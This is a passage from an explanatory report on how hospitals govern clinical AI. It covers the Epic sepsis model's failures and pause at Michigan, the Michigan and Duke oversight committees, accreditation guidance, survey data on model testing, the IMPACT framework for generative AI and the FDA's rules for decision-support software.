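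Those extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers did not measure accuracy, but they point out that more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although it raised far more alerts for those who did. If that was also true at Michigan in April, a higher threshold might have reduced the alerts without giving up the model. But choosing a new threshold takes data and time, and the nurses needed relief immediately. Pausing the model was sensible because it was quick and easy to reverse, so "pause" describes the decision better than "decommission".

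Most dataset shift is less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues group its causes into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Several of their examples could easily affect an ICU. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so that a detectable level no longer means what it did. A routine update to the record system may change how it defines a variable. Doctors may start using a new set of standard orders, which changes when tests appear in the record.

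The letter splits the work of spotting such changes between the committee and clinicians. The committee monitors the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, and asks the IT department to announce changes that could affect a model. Clinicians report outputs that stop making sense. The committee must then tell whoever reported the problem that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, acted on it. The Michigan nurses reported the fault they saw, but it was easy to notice. If a change in the laboratory had lowered all patients' scores, the unit would have had fewer alerts, and few people report a lack of alerts.

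### Alerts and missed cases in 1,000 hospitalisations

The model already had serious weaknesses before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which staff would need to know about such a tool. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US research institute for heart, lung and blood disease, 2,552 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

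In 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag a third of them, or 22. It would raise 180 alerts in all, so 158 would be false.

| Per 1,000 hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 22 | 158 |
| **No alert** | 44 | 776 |

Staff would have to assess about eight patients for each true case. Nurses could see the 158 false alerts, since each one interrupted somebody, but not the 44 missed cases. The data needed to count the missed cases were available by the end of 2019, but the results came out in June 2021, more than a year after the pause. If a committee had ordered the count earlier, it could have known about both problems before the first COVID-19 patient arrived.

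Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, while Epic had relied on billing codes. The study's senior author conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a release from Michigan's health policy institute. But he objected that a definition based only on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A hospital therefore can't compare a supplier's accuracy figure with its own unless both define cases the same way.

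### Predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis

A sepsis warning is most useful when it comes before clinicians suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model could warn that early, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time cutting off its predictions at a different point.

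| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last measure the model did no better than chance (0.5). The figures in the top row are much better because they include predictions made after patients had met the criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the early predictions were poor partly because the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score partly reflected the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, the first order suggesting that sepsis was suspected came before the patient met the criteria. A positive predictive value of 5% means that staff would assess about 20 patients to find one with sepsis whom nobody was yet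 treating.

The fall probably had other causes too. The record holds less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders when treatment began, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The team also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its performance fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may also have contributed. It used each hospitalisation's highest score before the cut-off, and a patient with days of scores has more chances of a high one than a patient whose treatment began within hours. But the Epic model's performance fell more than the simple model's, which supports the view that the Epic model relied on what doctors had already done.

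Epic replied that other hospitals had used the model differently and got better results. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, a company spokesperson says that several organisations have published on its benefits for patients. A mediocre model could help if it prompted a useful check, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes. That study, by Cull and colleagues, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. It compared patients before and after the introduction and identified sepsis from billing codes, so it may have counted more mild cases once staff were looking for them, as could have happened at Duke.

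### The model's return and its second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original equation with many small decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis.

Michigan had meanwhile resumed using the first version, which it had decommissioned. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers four health systems, including Michigan, all of which used the first version for live alerts until they switched to the second. Michigan's data on the second version begin in November 2024. It is unclear when or why the hospital restarted the alerts. By then, its own researchers had published the finding that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and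 perhaps also the one about early predictions.

The second version did better than the first at all four systems and at every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At Michigan's threshold, 1,000 patients would produce about 25 true alerts and 164 false ones, with 16 cases missed. The earlier evaluation found about as many false alerts, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one also included emergency patients who went home.

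The researchers calculated the 60% after excluding the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria before a blood count was available, because the model needs one to make a reliable prediction in the first hour. If we count them as patients the model could not warn about, it caught about 42% of cases. Many of the excluded patients were presumably already ill when they arrived, and a doctor was about to see them anyway.

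The most useful figures for an intensive care unit come from Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, where Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. They explain that nearly everyone in an ICU has abnormal readings and a high risk of sepsis, so the model has more difficulty telling patients apart. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the first version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An ICU needs its own figures because a good hospital-wide average may come mostly from the emergency department.

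Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of early predictions and concluded that the second version did not get significantly worse. Their results support this for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, though a larger share of alerts were correct. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, so the second version may still depend partly on their suspicion.

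The same visits included 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's definition and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. A committee should choose a definition before it sees any results, or a supplier could pick the one that makes the tool look best. Organisations also do not automatically switch to a better version of a tool. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 were still using the first version.

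### Who votes at Michigan

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets out who decides whether the health system adopts an AI tool. The committee meets monthly for 90 minutes. A sponsor brings a request to the co-chairs, who check that the need is real, that nothing similar already exists and that data are available for testing. The committee then endorses or defers the tool.

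Nine units can vote: physician informatics, the chief medical office, innovation, nursing informatics, pathology informatics, radiology informatics, ethics, IT services, and quality. At least six must be present, and everyone voting has to agree. Pharmacy, research, the centre that manages hospital capacity, and several IT and data groups can advise but not vote. Lawyers and compliance staff attend as guests when needed.

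The committee has no dedicated seat for intensive care, working bedside nurses or patients. Individual members may have experience of intensive care and bedside nursing, but the closest to a patient representative is a guest from the Office of Patient Experience, who attends when asked. The people who vote may therefore not know that a 15-minute response, though easy on a ward round, is impossible during a resuscitation. A unit could partly address this by sending an intensivist and a nurse to any meeting about a tool it will use, and the charter already allows for outside experts.

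Approval requires a unanimous vote of those present, so one ethicist or nurse can stop a tool that everyone else wants, but only if they attend. A vote counts with six of the nine units present, even if the absent three are nursing, ethics and quality. Low attendance also makes approval more likely. If each unit had a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a request would pass 39% of the time with all nine present and 53% of the time with six. Requiring nursing and the affected unit to attend would help more than raising the quorum.

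The charter's criteria for endorsement are a demonstrated need, an executive sponsor, a technical owner, good documentation and no added bias. They do not require a minimum accuracy or evidence that patients benefit. To assess accuracy, the committee can have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether staff should use it, and it can run several similar models at once to compare them.

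### ABCDS Oversight at Duke

Duke organized its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight committee around the stages of a tool's life, from first proposal to daily use. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists Michael Pencina, the medical school's vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the health system's chief health information officer, as co-chairs.

Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The regulation subcommittee has a university lawyer, a head of regulatory affairs and the director of the board that reviews research on patients. A biostatistician and an obstetrician who works in data science lead the evaluation subcommittee, and two physicians in clinical informatics lead the one on implementation and monitoring. The main committee also includes the chief nursing information officer, a nursing professor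 who studies fairness in AI, a surgeon and a head of innovation. As at Michigan, nobody is listed as representing intensive care or patients.

Lawyers and regulatory staff have a larger role at Duke than at Michigan, where they attend as guests. They can tell a team early that its tool may count as a medical device or that its trial needs ethical approval. Duke has also assigned monitoring to named people, while Michigan's charter assigns it to nobody in particular.

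Some of the reviewers have built tools. Armando Bedoya, who co-wrote the 2018 plan for Sepsis Watch, co-chairs the subcommittee that monitors models in use. People with his knowledge are scarce, and a committee without them could miss faults that a developer would recognise. These reviewers should still leave the decision to others when their own work is under review.

The committee's portfolio began in January 2021 and had grown to 52 models, or about three new ones a month, when Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues described it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (2022). Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes the committee as overseeing predictive models for patient care. Duke Health has since described a wider remit that also covers AI in operations. Under this remit, Duke keeps an inventory of tools and checks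 each one from its development or purchase through its use.

A committee approves a model once, but monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, so the workload grows as models are added. If a yearly check of one model takes an analyst three days, checking 52 models takes 156 days, or most of a working year. Michigan's regular schedule gives its committee 18 hours of meetings a year, which would allow about 20 minutes for each of 52 models and leave no time for new requests. Most of the checking therefore has to happen outside the meetings, and the hospital has to pay someone to do it.

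### The powers a committee needs

A committee's membership and voting rules matter only if its decisions change which tools staff use. The table compares five committee powers as the two hospitals describe them.

| Power | Michigan | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| See every tool | Sponsors "should" seek endorsement | Keeps an inventory |
| Refuse a tool | Any voter present can block endorsement | Reviews and approves models |
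| Attach conditions | Can require a six-month silent run | Evaluates tools at each stage |
| Demand data | Has a data science lead and analysts | Has an evaluation subcommittee |
| Stop a tool | No clause in the charter | Monitors tools, with no stopping rule described |

Michigan's committee gets much of its power from the IT department, which seeks its guidance before assigning staff or money to an AI tool. This works well for software that has to connect to the record system, but less well for tools that don't need IT's help, such as a ventilator with a built-in learned model or a public LLM that a resident consults about a case on a phone. In the European survey, the AI that intensive care staff had most often encountered was a ventilator mode. To learn about such tools, a committee also needs the purchasing and medical equipment departments to report to it. Duke's checks at the point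 of purchase come closer to this.

Control over resources is also weaker than a ban. The committee sends funding recommendations to a separate IT management committee and gives IT services guidance that they seek but don't have to follow. A hospital that wants refusals to be binding should prohibit anyone from connecting an AI tool to patient data or using it in care without approval.

Conditional approval can be more useful than a plain yes or no, because it lets a unit learn about a tool before relying on it. But a six-month silent run gives a single ICU limited information. Suppose the unit admits 500 patients in that time and 50 develop sepsis. If the model catches 30 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a model that misses two thirds of cases, but too wide to choose between two decent ones. The committee could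 also limit the tool to certain patients, require a nurse to review its alerts, or let the approval lapse after a year unless someone presents new results.

Michigan has been unusually good at obtaining data. Its charter lists four people who worked on the 2021 validation (one voting member, one executive sponsor and two advisers) and three others who helped test the second version. Few hospitals have so many staff who can check a supplier's claims, so most would need a purchase contract that gives them a right to the data. That right should cover every score the model produces, including scores too low to trigger an alert, because the hospital needs those to count missed cases.

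Stopping a tool is the one power Michigan has used, yet its charter does not mention it. In an emergency, members would have to work out whether withdrawing a tool requires a vote and whether that vote must be unanimous. If so, the unanimity rule that protects patients from a bad approval would also let a single member keep a failing tool running. Monthly meetings are also too slow for emergencies. A named person should be able to pause alerts at any hour, and the committee can review the decision afterwards.

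Automatic monitoring would help that person, though perhaps less than expected. In the weekly figures from the 24-hospital study, the share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10% for nine weeks, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21%. A warning set at 12% would have gone off at the end of the third week after the first COVID-19 case, no more than about a week before Michigan's pause, and the nurses were nearly as fast. Monitoring is more useful when alerts become too rare, because staff are unlikely to notice that.

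It would also work less well in a single ICU. A 20-bed unit with alerts for 9% of patients each day would expect about 13 a week, and a weekly count anywhere from 6 to 19 could be due to chance. The unit would notice if alerts doubled, but it could take weeks to notice a rise of a third, so it would still depend on its nurses to speak up.

A committee that pauses a tool should hide the alerts but keep calculating the scores, so that it can check whether the fault has passed. Michigan seems to have kept calculating scores after its April pause, since Kamran and colleagues had them through December 2020. When it pauses the tool, the committee should also record what would justify a restart, such as a maximum number of false alerts for each true one and a minimum share of cases caught. Otherwise the tool can return simply because the crisis is over. Once it is back, it can be hard to replace.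 The study of the second version could not test both versions silently side by side, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

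## Accreditation standards and hospitals' capacity to meet them

Michigan and Duke wrote their own rules for AI and employ researchers who can test a supplier's claims. Hospitals without such staff can start from outside standards. The main accreditor of hospitals in the United States is the Joint Commission, an independent non-profit that says it evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops good practice with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. The Joint Commission added a certification in 2026. The guidance and certification are voluntary and apply to a whole hospital, with no separate rules for intensive care.

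### The seven elements of the 2025 guidance

The Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers clinical, administrative and operational tools. Its seven elements leave many decisions to each hospital.

| Element | What hospitals should do | What is optional or unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Create a formal structure, name a leader with technical expertise, keep the board informed | Who votes, and who can refuse or stop a tool |
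| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and explain how the hospital uses AI | When to notify patients or ask for consent |
| Data security | Encrypt data, control access, plan for breaches | Contract rights to data on the tool's local performance |
| Quality monitoring | Ask how the supplier tested the tool, then keep testing it | How often, on how many patients, and the pass mark |
| Safety reporting | Record AI errors and near misses, and share them confidentially | Whether to report outside the hospital at all |
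| Risk and bias | Document known risks and check results for the patients served | How large a difference between groups is acceptable |
| Training | Give each tool's users documents and training for their role | General AI education for all staff |

Under the guidance on local validation, a hospital should ask before buying a tool whether the supplier is willing to adjust it or test it on patients like the hospital's own. The hospital should also establish that someone has tested the tool for the populations the hospital serves. This guidance is weaker than it appears, because a supplier's own test could satisfy both requests even if it defined sepsis differently from the hospital or gave no separate result for the ICU.

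The two bodies tell hospitals to base their monitoring of a tool on how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, including nearly all AI decision support in intensive care, need more frequent checks. A hospital can monitor a tool using its own staff, a contractor or the supplier's dashboard. The dashboard is cheapest, but the supplier decides what it displays. The guidance also recommends agreeing on how the hospital will hear about updates, so that it knows when to run an extra check.

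Hospitals should treat an unsafe recommendation, or a sharp drop in performance after an update, like any other safety event. They can then send an anonymised report to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports confidentially. Pooled reports could reveal a fault that looks like chance at a single hospital. They would still leave out most missed cases, because staff rarely notice them.

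The training element puts knowledge of the particular tool first, which fits the evidence on what staff need. Joint Commission and CHAI list overreliance among the risks of AI, but they don't ask hospitals to measure whether staff catch wrong outputs, so a hospital could follow all seven elements and still not know whether its human review works.

### The 2026 certification

Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the five areas that the Joint Commission's certification standards cover: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating safety, performance and responsible use; and transparency, education and training. Hospitals, health systems and critical access hospitals (very small, remote ones) can earn the certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance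 Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. CHAI released its playbooks, which turn the guidance into practical steps, at about the same time, and its chief executive calls the playbooks and the certification "tightly aligned" in MedWrench's *Joint Commission releases responsible use of AI in healthcare certification*.

The five headings do not include safety reporting, which is a separate element of the guidance. It may be covered under monitoring, but a hospital would need to check the detailed standards to confirm this.

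The certification covers the organisation, not its products. In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification. Its announcement, *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026), says the award shows that the network has safeguards, monitoring, education and accountability in place. An intensivist there still can't infer from the award that a particular sepsis alert is accurate. It is also too early to know whether certified hospitals catch more errors than others.

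Canadian hospitals have had less prompting to oversee AI. When Watts was helping a hospital board prepare for its 2026 accreditation survey, neither Accreditation Canada's standards nor those of HIROC, a Canadian health care insurer, named AI as something the board should oversee (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026). The three lawyers argue that Ontario boards already have that duty under general hospital law, and they wrote their guide, *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals*, to fill the gap.

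### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. The team analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota. Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or developed their own models. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers are concerned about a growing digital divide. The link between developing models and testing them makes sense, because a team that can build a model already has the data and skills to check one.

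The next wave of the survey, from 2024, suggests that the divide did grow. The table, which uses figures from Chang and colleagues, shows the share of hospitals with predictive AI that had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring in use, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
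| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system and independent hospitals widened from 22 to 35 percentage points. The small fall among independents could be chance, since only about 170 of them used predictive AI, but they clearly didn't share in the improvement. Including hospitals that evaluated only some or a few models raises the 2024 figures for all hospitals to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. These higher figures aren't comparable with the 61% and 44% from Nong and colleagues, which are close to the 2023 shares of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

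Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI at all (37%, compared with 86% in systems). Together, the two sets of figures mean that about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of system hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they have tested most of it for accuracy. Poorly tested models are therefore not only a problem at small hospitals, which test less but also have fewer models to test.

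The hospitals reported these answers themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals invited replied. A "yes" doesn't show how good the test was, what it found, or whether anyone acted on it. Michigan tested its sepsis model thoroughly and later resumed using it.

Responsibility for the testing is also sometimes unclear. Three quarters of the hospitals surveyed said that more than one person or group was accountable, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. That works when each has a different task, but if four groups share the same task, each can assume that another has done it.

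Some committees lack a full list of the AI tools they oversee. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the tools running in clinical areas.

### Committee workload

CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. According to the American Hospital Association article *Avoiding Missteps*, the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. It also dropped the supplier of a tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients, because the supplier couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. The committee had unusual leverage because the contract was up for renegotiation. A hospital halfway through a five-year contract might have had to keep the tool or pay to leave.

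Some health systems struggle more with the number of AI tools than with authority over them. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. It used to track them in spreadsheets and keep suppliers' information in Word documents.

If a hospital reviewed 12 new tools a month in a single 90-minute meeting, the length of Michigan's, each tool would get 7.5 minutes. With 25 people attending, the meeting would take 37.5 hours of staff time and still leave too little discussion to question a supplier's accuracy figure. After a year the hospital would have 214 tools, and checking each of them annually would add about 18 items to every meeting. The agenda would then have 30 items, with three minutes for each.

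The usual solution is to grade review by risk. Of the 12 new tools, perhaps eight handle scheduling or routine paperwork, and a senior IT manager can approve them outside the meeting. Three more might need ten minutes each. That leaves an hour for the tool that suggests vasopressor doses in the ICU. HIMSS's *The CEO's Guide to AI Governance in Healthcare*, a promotional page for a conference, puts deterioration prediction and treatment recommendations in its highest tier. Grading therefore gives an ICU's tools more scrutiny by taking other items off the agenda.

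A tool's grade should depend on how staff use it, because a product that is harmless in one job can be dangerous in another. Intermountain Health's chief executive told the AHA meeting about software that summarises records. When a nurse noted that housekeeping was preparing a room, the software wrote that the care team had "cleaned the patient". That error would be embarrassing in a discharge letter, but a similar one in a summary that an intensivist reads at the start of a shift could suggest that a patient had received a treatment that nobody gave. HIMSS's page puts support for clinical documentation in its middle tier, which would be too low for that use.

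Hospitals also need someone to test AI tools before the committee meets. Mount Sinai in New York, with more than 100 uses of AI, has an independent assurance laboratory that tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm. It makes a recommendation to the governance team and monitors the tools once they are in use. Because the laboratory supplies the test results, the committee can spend its time deciding whether a tool's benefit justifies its risk.

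Both systems are using software from a company called Signal 1 to reduce this work. Inova helped develop the software, and its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, told TechTarget that standard sets of measures now cover about 95% of what is needed to monitor a tool. Mount Sinai had used the platform for only six weeks and was still testing whether it matched the laboratory's own process. The remaining 5% may matter most in an ICU. For example, a standard accuracy measure wouldn't show that a sepsis model raises its alerts after doctors have already ordered antibiotics, so someone would have to think to check the timing.

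### Options for small hospitals

A hospital with one intensivist on duty and no data scientist can't copy Mount Sinai. The Joint Commission and CHAI allow for this by not requiring a separate AI committee and by letting hospitals run monitoring through their existing quality and safety work. *Building practical AI governance in healthcare* describes an organisation that placed its AI committee under an existing digital health committee and began with simplified requirements that it could expand later.

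The guide by Watts and colleagues gives a small hospital the most ready-made material, including a sample policy, report templates and a 20-question checklist for the board. It sorts tools into four risk tiers, which determine who approves them. The chief information or technology officer can approve a low-risk operational tool. For clinical decision support, a senior medical officer must endorse the tool and the chief executive must approve it. Agentic AI, which carries out several steps without a person starting each one, needs a prior decision by the board. Managers must tell the board about serious incidents within 48 hours.

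Under this scheme, a hospital in northern Ontario would have the same components as a Toronto teaching hospital, on a smaller scale. That works for policies and reports, but less well for the independent validation that Watts and colleagues want for high-risk clinical tools, because a small hospital has to solve the same statistical problem with fewer patients. If its ICU saw 15 patients with sepsis in six months and a model caught nine, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. If ten such hospitals tested the model together and it caught 90 of 150, the range would narrow to about 52% to 68%.

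Pooling like this needs an organisation to run it. Toronto's teaching hospitals already have a shared group whose mission includes developing or buying AI tools together, according to T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto's centre for AI in medicine. In October 2026, T-CAIREM released a free governance framework with input from all 15 members of the city's academic hospital network. It covers a tool from first evaluation to retirement. T-CAIREM says a system approved for drafting notes may need an entirely different assessment before anyone uses it to recommend treatment. Skipping that assessment is the mistake to avoid with software like Intermountain's. Smaller hospitals elsewhere could use the framework, but they would have to find their own partners for testing.

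Even a good pooled result can't replace local checks because the right alert threshold varies between hospitals. Each hospital would still have to count its own alerts and review the cases the model missed, but a nurse and a doctor could do that for 15 patients in an afternoon or two.

Hospitals can also pay an outside company to manage and monitor their AI. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) reports that Signal 1 offers this service. Outside monitoring has an advantage over a supplier's own dashboard because the monitoring company didn't build the model. The hospital still needs a named clinician who reads the reports and can have the tool switched off. Hospitals that can't pay can use CHAI's frameworks and playbooks, which CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) says are all free and suit organisations of any size.

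### The IMPACT framework for generative AI

Sensitivity and positive predictive value suit a model that gives a score, but not an LLM that writes three paragraphs about a patient, since parts of the answer may be right and others wrong. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) proposes 21 qualities for reviewers to judge, grouped into six domains. The domains might apply as follows to advice about a patient with sepsis, heart failure and falling blood pressure.

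| Domain | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Integration | Does the advice take account of the heart failure, or is it general sepsis advice? |
| Mastery | Is the reasoning sound, and is the uncertainty clear? |
| Precision | Are the drugs, doses and facts correct and up to date? |
| Applicability | Could this unit carry out the plan now? |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the plan cover the lungs, the kidneys and the patient's own wishes? |
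| Timeliness | Does the most urgent step come first, with a time to reassess? |

The team drafted 24 items and asked a panel to vote on whether each was necessary. It measured agreement with the content validity ratio:

*(votes for "necessary" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel*

The ratio is 1 if every voter supports an item and 0 if exactly half do. An item needed at least 30 of the 42 votes to stay. The items that stayed averaged 36 votes, which gives a ratio of (36 − 21) ÷ 21, or 0.71. Accuracy of content got all 42 votes. "Next-step planning" got 29 and was dropped, along with "alternative options" and "mechanistic understanding".

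This shows that the panel thought the items were important, but it does not establish that a high score makes patients safer. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked scores to patients' outcomes. The panel came from 12 countries and regions, but 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. Only three of the 58 people who reviewed the draft were ICU nurses, and no patients took part.

The team has since added a scale from very poor to excellent for scoring each item. In a study it had submitted for publication, eight clinicians scored LLM reports on ICU cases and agreed well with one another, with a coefficient of 0.84 where 1 is perfect. An LLM evaluator agreed with the clinicians more closely, at 0.98. Such an evaluator could let a hospital score far more outputs than its staff could read. But LLMs tend to make similar mistakes, so clinicians should continue to check a sample,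 especially of the outputs that score high.

A total score would be dangerous because it could hide a serious error. If a hospital gave each of the 21 items up to five points, an answer that recommended ten times the correct dose but was otherwise excellent might get one point for accuracy and still score 101 out of 105. A committee that uses IMPACT should therefore make accuracy a condition of passing, whatever the total. IMPACT also covers only the text of an answer, so the hospital would have to test residents to learn whether a tired one would notice the wrong dose.

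### Whether committees are too slow or too lenient

People who run health systems often worry that committees delay useful tools. Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, told the AHA meeting about software that identifies possible victims of human trafficking in emergency departments in Arizona, and said he wished it could spread faster. His committee's dashboard tracks 260 active AI tools. It also shows that 120 people died in North American hospital car parks and garages last year, as a reminder that AI isn't the only risk in a hospital. The comparison would be more persuasive alongside a reliable count of deaths to which AI had contributed, but nobody has one, and producing one would require better incident reporting.

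Delaying a tool that works can lead to deaths. If Kaiser Permanente's deterioration programme lowered deaths among flagged patients by the estimated 3.8 percentage points, a six-month delay at a hospital with 400 such patients a year would lead to about eight more deaths. Families would not know that a committee's timetable had contributed, so these deaths would attract less attention than one caused by a bad recommendation.

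The opposite complaint is that committees approve nearly everything. If all 260 of CommonSpirit's active tools went through its committee, the 17 refusals would be about 6% of its decisions. That could mean the committee is lenient, or that sponsors withdraw weak proposals before they reach it. The survey figures are more worrying. In 2024, nearly three in ten hospitals with predictive AI did not report testing most of their models for accuracy. Many hospitals also adopted the first Epic sepsis model before independent researchers showed how many cases it missed.

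In intensive care, lenient approval currently looks more dangerous than slow approval. Few ICU tools have been shown to help patients, so the average tool awaiting approval is unlikely to help as much as the Kaiser programme did, and a bad one distracts staff who have little attention to spare. For scheduling software, however, a six-month wait for approval is mostly wasted time.

A committee can also use the wait for an ICU tool to test it. Intermountain aims to get from idea to decision in 30 days, which is too short to learn how a sepsis model performs but long enough to decide whether to start a silent run. The committee could set the date for a final decision when the run begins. If it also reported to the board how long each kind of tool had waited and how many tools it had stopped after approval, the hospital could begin to tell which complaint applied to its committee.

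## The legal line between advising and deciding

Certification is voluntary, and a committee's rules bind only its own hospital. The law distinguishes software that advises clinicians from software that in effect decides for them. In the United States, advisory software can be used in an ICU without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The European Union treats much of the same software as high-risk and places legal duties on both hospitals and developers. Courts mostly decide who pays when bad advice harms a patient.

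### Four criteria for unregulated advice

Congress drew the American line in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of the Act's criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. In plain terms, the developer must intend the software to:

1. avoid analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment;
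2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline;
3. support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The guidance shows how the FDA reads the Act but isn't binding. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

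The first criterion matters more in intensive care than almost anywhere else. The FDA counts a single blood pressure reading in a patient's record as medical information, but it can count repeated readings as a pattern. Its examples of devices include software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for deterioration. ICU monitors record far more often than hourly, so a model that reads them directly would probably be a device even if its advice were easy to check and the decision were not urgent.

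The fourth criterion concerns human review. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who should use the software, for which patients, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. Complex software can still meet the criteria. At an FDA webinar in October 2022, Brendan O'Leary, then acting head of the agency's digital health centre, said that even deep neural networks could. An official gave a similar answer about LLMs at an FDA town hall in March 2026.

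### The 2022 guidance and the January 2026 revision

The FDA issued its first final guidance in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed both versions. Its *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) contains the 2022 text, despite its title, and its *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) contains the revision. The table compares the points that matter most to an ICU.

| Software or data | September 2022 | January 2026 |
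|---|---|---|
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The same exception can apply |
| A list of options, ranked or not | Can meet criterion 3 | Can meet criterion 3 |
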